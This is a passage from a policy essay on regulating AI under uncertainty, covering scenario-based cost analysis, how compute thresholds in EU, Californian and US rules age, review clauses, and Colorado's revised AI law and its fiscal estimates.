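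Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at around 6%. *AI 2027*'s lead author may have the better long-range record, since Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* described that author's 2021 forecast as a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed. This is a reader's impression rather than a count of correct predictions, and one good forecast is too little evidence that the same person will be right about the next four years.

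An official can calculate expected costs under several forecasts instead of choosing one. If fast growth has a 35% chance and the other two futures are equally likely, the expected cost is 41.5 with no rule, about 30.8 with the fixed rule and about 21.5 with the staged rule. The recommendation is the same for any probability of fast growth between 10% and 35%, so forecasters within that range don't need to agree on the exact number.

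### Objections to using scenarios

Critics object that analysts can get the answer they want by choosing the scenarios. Without fast growth in the table, having no rule ties with the staged rule at a maximum regret of 5. Adding a more extreme future can also change the result. Suppose that in an explosion of AI capabilities, having no rule costs 1,000, the staged rule costs 950 because its stricter duties arrive too late, and the fixed rule costs 900. The staged rule's maximum regret then rises from 5 to 50, so the fixed rule, at 20, becomes the minimax choice, even if the chance of the explosion is one in a billion.

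The choice under minimax regret can even depend on a policy that nobody would adopt. A subsidy for AI might, for example, cost 30 under slow growth, gain 3 under steady growth and cost 200 under fast growth. Its maximum regret is 160, so officials would never choose it. But it reduces the lowest possible cost under steady growth from 15 to −3, which raises the staged rule's maximum regret to 21, while the fixed rule's stays at 20. Officials would now choose the fixed rule, although neither rule has changed. The statistician Herman Chernoff criticised minimax regret for this kind of reversal in 1954.

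These problems are good reasons not to follow minimax regret automatically, but weaker reasons to return to a single baseline, which is also a choice of scenario and gives every other future a probability of zero. Officials can address most of the problem by publishing the whole table and the probabilities at which the recommendation changes. A reader who thinks the explosion is absurd can then ignore that column. Robust decision making also leaves less room for picking convenient scenarios, because analysts search a wide range of inputs for failures, though they can still rig the result by making the ranges too narrow.

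The other common complaint is that scenarios take too much work. The Centre for Future Generations spent from August 2024 to April 2025 on a set of AI scenarios, starting with 25 factors that might shape AI and updating the scenarios as the technology changed. A Commission impact assessment takes about a year on average, so officials who built scenarios from scratch could spend most of that time on them. *Shaping the future of uncertainty*, from the Government Actuary's Department, also said in September 2026 that it was still difficult to build uncertainty into decisions consistently and that the methods had to be practical for routine use.

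Departments can avoid most of this work if they share a set of scenarios. British officials already do this for transport, using a common set around a core forecast. The UK government's *Uncertainty guidance updates* puts the lowest traffic growth rate in the set at typically about half the core rate. Since April 2025, the UK government's *Green Book supplementary guidance* has also included standardised climate scenarios. A shared set makes it harder for a department to leave out a future in which its preferred policy fails, and makes assessments easier to compare.

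A shared set of scenarios for AI would need a much wider range than the one for traffic, and far more frequent updates. Any mistake in it would also affect every department that used it. But the British government has already paid for two sets of AI scenarios. A department that adds its own costs to the latest set needs only nine figures to compare three policies under three rates of progress, which is little extra work for a rule expected to cost hundreds of millions of euros.

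## Rules designed to be revised

The staged rule in the scenario example does well under fast growth only if somebody notices that capabilities have passed the set level and has the power to tighten the duties. Legislators can provide for both in several ways.

| Device | What someone has to measure | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Whether the rule is worth renewing | The legislature | Colorado's 60-day period for fixing violations ends in 2030 |
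| Review clause | Costs and effects so far | Officials report, legislators act | Yearly check of the AI Act's lists |
| Delegated power | Whether a change meets criteria in the law | The agency that holds the power | The Commission can add high-risk uses |
| Numerical trigger | One number per model or company | Whoever may change the number | 10^25 operations in the AI Act |
| Sandbox | How a product behaves in a supervised trial | The regulator running the trial | National AI sandboxes in the EU |
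| Staged duties | Whether firms and authorities are ready | Usually legislators, in advance | The AI Act's series of start dates |

If the legislature does nothing, a rule with an expiry date ends, while a rule with only a review clause stays in force. An expiry date is therefore a bad choice for a rule against catastrophic harm, which could lapse because of an unrelated political quarrel. Legislators can also renew an expiring rule without much thought. The USA Patriot Act of 2001 gave 16 surveillance provisions an expiry date, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent.

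Delegated powers are faster because nobody has to pass a new law. Under the AI Act as passed in 2024, the Commission can add a use to the high-risk list if it is at least as risky as those already there. The change takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, which they can extend to six. But the new use has to fall within one of eight listed areas, such as education or employment, so adding companion chatbots would probably require a new law.

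A rule can also take effect when an event occurs, as in the European Commission's omnibus proposal, which would have waited until the standards were ready. The final law instead sets fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but apply even if nobody is ready. The proposal would also have removed the Commission's power to make codes of practice for general-purpose models binding across the EU. That power is one of the quicker ways to update developers' obligations.

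A sandbox lets a company try out a product under a regulator's supervision, and the regulator can learn from it before writing detailed rules. The best-known evidence comes from British finance, where firms that entered the regulator's sandbox later raised about 15% more capital. This doesn't show that the regulator wrote better rules afterwards.

### Why governments chose training compute

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's 2025 law on frontier models also uses 10^26, but counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. It puts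 its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

Regulators care about what a model can do, but nobody can test a model before it exists. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists three advantages of using compute as a threshold: there are fairly well-established ways to measure it, a developer can estimate it before training, and the companies that run data centres could verify it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that a high threshold places no burden on most of the industry, because only a few companies can afford such large training runs.

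According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), regulators depend on the figures companies report, and no jurisdiction has an independent technical way to check them.

In the EU, the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, and the law lists better algorithms as a reason to do so. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no such risk. In California, only the legislature can change the state's threshold.

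### How the thresholds aged

A compute threshold can become outdated in two ways. Companies train larger models, so more models exceed it, including some that are no longer remarkable. Better algorithms also let developers reach a given capability with less compute, so dangerous models can fall below the threshold.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the compute used for the largest models has roughly quadrupled every year. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations, and the compute needed for it then falls by two-thirds each year.

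| Years later | Needed for the same capability | Used by the largest models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 6.4 × 10^27 |

A regulator has to lower the threshold every year to cover everyone with this capability, but raise it to cover only the most advanced developers. After three years, the two thresholds differ by a factor of more than 1,700. If the legislature doesn't say which purpose the threshold serves, a reviewer can't tell whether the number is wrong.

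In the 1990s, the US government controlled exports of fast computers using a limit on operations per second, which it raised repeatedly because ordinary computers kept catching up. For civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, the limit rose 27-fold, from 7,000 million in 1996 to 190,000 million in 2002. Officials found it harder to explain why a new limit was right than to revise the old one. In 2002, congressional auditors complained that the government had not properly analysed what the latest increase would mean for national security.

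With AI, a regulator could have overestimated how much computation the best models would use in training. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations in training. An official who had started from GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 in March 2023 and assumed a doubling every six months would have expected the largest models to use about 10^27 by the beginning of 2026, more than ten times what some of the best models used.

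California's law requires a report before the release of a new frontier model, but a model trained with less than 10^26 operations doesn't count as one, however capable it is. The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 has held up better, because it still covers models between the two figures and the Commission can add models below it.

In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored ones might soon be enough. Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training, backslashN adds. Vladimir Nesov replied by pointing to the word "most", since Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10^26, in which case the threshold still covers them.

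Developers can also deliberately stay below a threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four ways to do so: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using more compute when the model answers questions. Training compute doesn't include the last of these.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these problems. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends against using training compute alone, and says it may work best as a cheap way to find developers who deserve a closer look. *Beyond Training* takes a similar view but adds that a filter at the training stage can't govern what happens to a model afterwards.

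In this invented example, 1,000 new models appear in a year, ten of them dangerous, and a proper evaluation costs €500,000 per model.

| Who gets evaluated | Models | Cost | Dangerous models found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | €500 million | 10 |
| Models above 10^25 | 150 | €75 million | 9 |
| Models above 10^26 | 50 | €25 million | 5 |

Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 costs €50 million and finds four additional dangerous models, or €12.5 million for each. Evaluating every model would cost another €425 million to find the one that remains. A threshold that misses some dangerous models can therefore still be the best choice, but the regulator needs to estimate how many it misses. It could do this by evaluating a small random sample of models below the threshold every year.

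### Other things to measure

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes thresholds based on a developer's revenue or spending, which are fairly easy to apply. They won't go out of date just because algorithms improve. But they can miss a small company with a dangerous model, and they can cover a large company whose models are unremarkable. California partly avoids the second problem by requiring both high revenue and high compute.

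Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators care about. Their main drawback is that they can't trigger duties that apply during training, because the model has to exist first. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests using them to recalibrate the compute threshold, which an expert panel would revise regularly. This seems sensible because the developer could still find out before training whether the rule applied, and the regulator would have a reason for each change.

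OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but argued that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, so it avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold. But it doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A regulator would also have to make all companies measure loss on the same text, because some text is easier to predict.

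Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. A regulator could learn more from these measurements about how fast the next models might arrive than about how dangerous the current ones are. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures from inside the company, which matters because nobody without inside access could collect them.

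A government could also choose duties that need updating less often. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency, which California, New York and Illinois have adopted, is the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. A duty to publish safety commitments should become outdated more slowly than a list of required tests. But the law still has to define who must publish them, and that definition can become outdated as quickly as any other.

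### Whether scheduled reviews happen

In 2007, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied how nine agencies reviewed their existing rules. The agencies had completed more than 1,300 reviews between 2001 and 2006. Reviews required by law mostly ended with no change, while reviews agencies chose to do led to changes more often. Agencies presumably choose to review rules they already suspect are faulty, so mandatory reviews may still be useful, but the results suggest that a review clause alone rarely changes much.

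Some reviews come very late. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its main air quality standards every five years. The agency set its lead standard in 1978 and didn't change it until 2008, when, under a court-ordered timetable, it made the limit ten times stricter.

Reviews of the GDPR have kept closer to schedule. The Commission published its first report one month late, in 2020, and its second two months late, in 2024. Neither report led directly to a proposal to change companies' main duties. The Commission proposed such changes only in 2025, as part of its general drive to simplify EU law.

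The AI Act requires the Commission to check every year whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need changing. The Commission consulted the public on this in the summer of 2025, but it is unclear whether it has completed either of the two yearly checks due so far. The list of banned practices grew in 2026 through the omnibus rather than a scheduled review.

Under the Act as passed in 2024, the Commission must also evaluate the whole law by August 2029. After the postponement, that is only 20 months after the rules start for listed high-risk uses and 12 months after they start for AI in products. Officials will have to gather most of their evidence earlier, so the first full evaluation may contain little about what the high-risk rules achieved.

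California's Department of Technology must report by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Kaplan's disclosure came four weeks before that deadline, so the first report will be a good test of whether officials can use a review clause to respond to new evidence. The department can only make recommendations. If legislators passed a new definition in 2027, it would normally take effect in January 2028, more than a year after the disclosure.

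### Colorado's 2024 law

Colorado substantially changed its AI law before it applied, without a scheduled review. Legislators passed the law in May 2024 to protect people from discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, loans, health care and similar matters. From February 2026, it would have required companies to manage risks, write impact assessments of their own systems and review them every year.

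In August 2025 Governor Polis called a special session, saying Colorado's AI law had inadvertently imposed high costs on businesses and the state. Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act* counts four competing bills and more than 150 lobbyists. After six days, legislators only delayed the law's start to 30 June 2026 (The Colorado Sun, 2025). They introduced a replacement on 1 May 2026, and Polis signed it on 14 May. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, the new law is narrower than the old one, which the state never implemented.

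The state's analysts write a fiscal note on each bill, which covers the government's own revenue and spending but not the cost to companies. The estimates for the various versions were very different:

| Date | Estimate | Cost to state agencies |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Official note on the 2024 law | No new funding needed |
| August 2024 | Judicial Department, for itself | $673,957 in the first year |
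| August 2025 | State presentation on the 2024 law | $2.5–5 million |
| August 2025 | Official note on a broader replacement | At least $4.4 million, then $7.1 million a year |
| May 2026 | Official note on the 2026 law | $56,286, once |

The $2.5–5 million estimate astonished Representative Titone, a sponsor of the 2024 law, who told the local television station Denver7 about the original fiscal note. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004* (2025) explains the difference. In 2024 the analysts thought the law did not clearly apply to any existing state system, because the systems that decided matters such as benefits followed rules written by people. Since then, suppliers had added generative AI to much of the agencies' ordinary software.

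But only part of the error came from changes in technology. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2024) records that the Judicial Department believed the law covered any work done by a computer rather than a person, and asked for 7.6 full-time positions. The analysts assumed a narrower meaning. In 2025 legislators gave the department half a position, based on the department's view that the law applied to an existing system for scoring the risk posed by people on probation. The department had probably asked for too much, but it was right that the definition was unclear.

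The later notes did not correct the estimate. Like the 2025 note, Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189* (2026) includes the cost of starting to implement the 2024 law in the baseline, assuming that existing budgets cover it. The analysts had first assumed that the law would need no new money, and later that agencies already had the money. None of the three notes gives a figure for the law's cost. The $56,286 is mostly for a part-time lawyer to help write the new rules.

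The replacement contains some provisions for learning from experience. From January 2028 the attorney general has to report every year on enforcement, and until 2030 companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation before the state can take them to court. Legislators will have at least two of these reports before the right to fix violations expires. But they can't tell from a count of enforcement actions whether discrimination has fallen, and a low count could mean either that companies comply or that nobody is checking.

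### The cost of keeping rules flexible

A company that expects a rule to change has less reason to prepare for it. Suppose preparing early costs 100 and rushing at the last minute costs 130. If the government postpones or rewrites the rule, the early work is wasted, but a company that waited has spent nothing. Early preparation is cheaper only if the chance of such a change is below about 23%. After the changes in the EU and Colorado, many companies could reasonably put the chance higher than that. If most of them wait, few will be ready when the rule takes effect, which becomes an argument for another delay.

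Colorado companies also face the opposite problem of too little time. The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt the detailed rules, and the duties begin on the same day. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, for at least 12 months after the final rules. The attorney general had promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw also complained that the state had published no figures on what the rules would cost businesses, which makes it hard to judge how long businesses need. That criticism is fair, even though a business lobby will usually ask for more time.

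Every revision is also another chance to lobby. Large companies can afford to take part every year, while consumer groups may have to choose which reviews to join. Delegating the decision to an agency doesn't solve this, since lobbyists will go to the agency instead. Limiting each review to a narrow question helps more. A review of whether a threshold of 10^26 training operations still identifies the most capable models is harder to turn into a fight over the whole law.

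Even a review that happens on time may be too slow. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a threshold that starts out right is off by these factors just before each change takes effect:

| Review | Time to change the number | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Every year, by delegated act | 6 months | 5 times |
| Every year, by state law | 1 year | 9 times |
| Every four years, by new EU law | 3 years | About 2,200 times |

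A legislature could avoid much of this by writing scheduled changes into the rule, for instance by dividing the threshold by three every year unless the regulator decides otherwise. Companies would know the figure years ahead. The rate might be wrong, but it would have to be very wrong to do worse than a fixed threshold.

Delays before a rule takes effect also matter. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three bills in the US Congress that would create a regulator for advanced AI in the Commerce Department. They consider the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, the strongest. It would let officials limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow, without fixing the limit in law, so they could adjust it as they learned more. But most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress had passed it the day the article appeared, those measures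 would have begun in June 2028, while the AI Futures Project expects AI better than the best human researchers to arrive in 2027. The draft partly makes up for this delay by giving the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt AI development almost at once. It is sensible to start emergency powers before other measures, although an official without an evaluation system may not know when to use them.

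### What an assessment should record

A reviewer who finds that a rule cost five times as much as predicted needs to know which assumption failed. The assessment should therefore list each important assumption separately, with its source and date, the range officials considered plausible, and the value at which they would have recommended a different option. It should also specify what observation would prove the assumption wrong and who will look for it.

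| Assumption | Sign that it has failed | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| State computer systems follow rules written by people (Colorado) | A supplier adds generative AI to software an agency already uses | The state's IT office |
| 5–15% of AI systems are high-risk (EU) | The share in a representative sample is outside that range | National authorities |
| Standards will be ready before companies need them (EU) | The standards bodies miss a delivery date | The Commission |
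| The most capable models need more than 10^26 operations (California) | A model advances the frontier with less | Developers, if they have to report it |

Colorado's analysts could have checked their assumption when they wrote the note by asking suppliers about their plans. For the assumptions about standards and compute, officials could have named in advance the date or model that would prompt a new calculation.

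Disagreements should be included in the record too. The 2024 Colorado note summarizes the Judicial Department's objection in one paragraph, including the amount of money, the number of staff and the reading of the law behind those figures. A later reader can see from this that the two sides disagreed about what counted as an AI system, and that no forecast of AI progress would have settled the disagreement.
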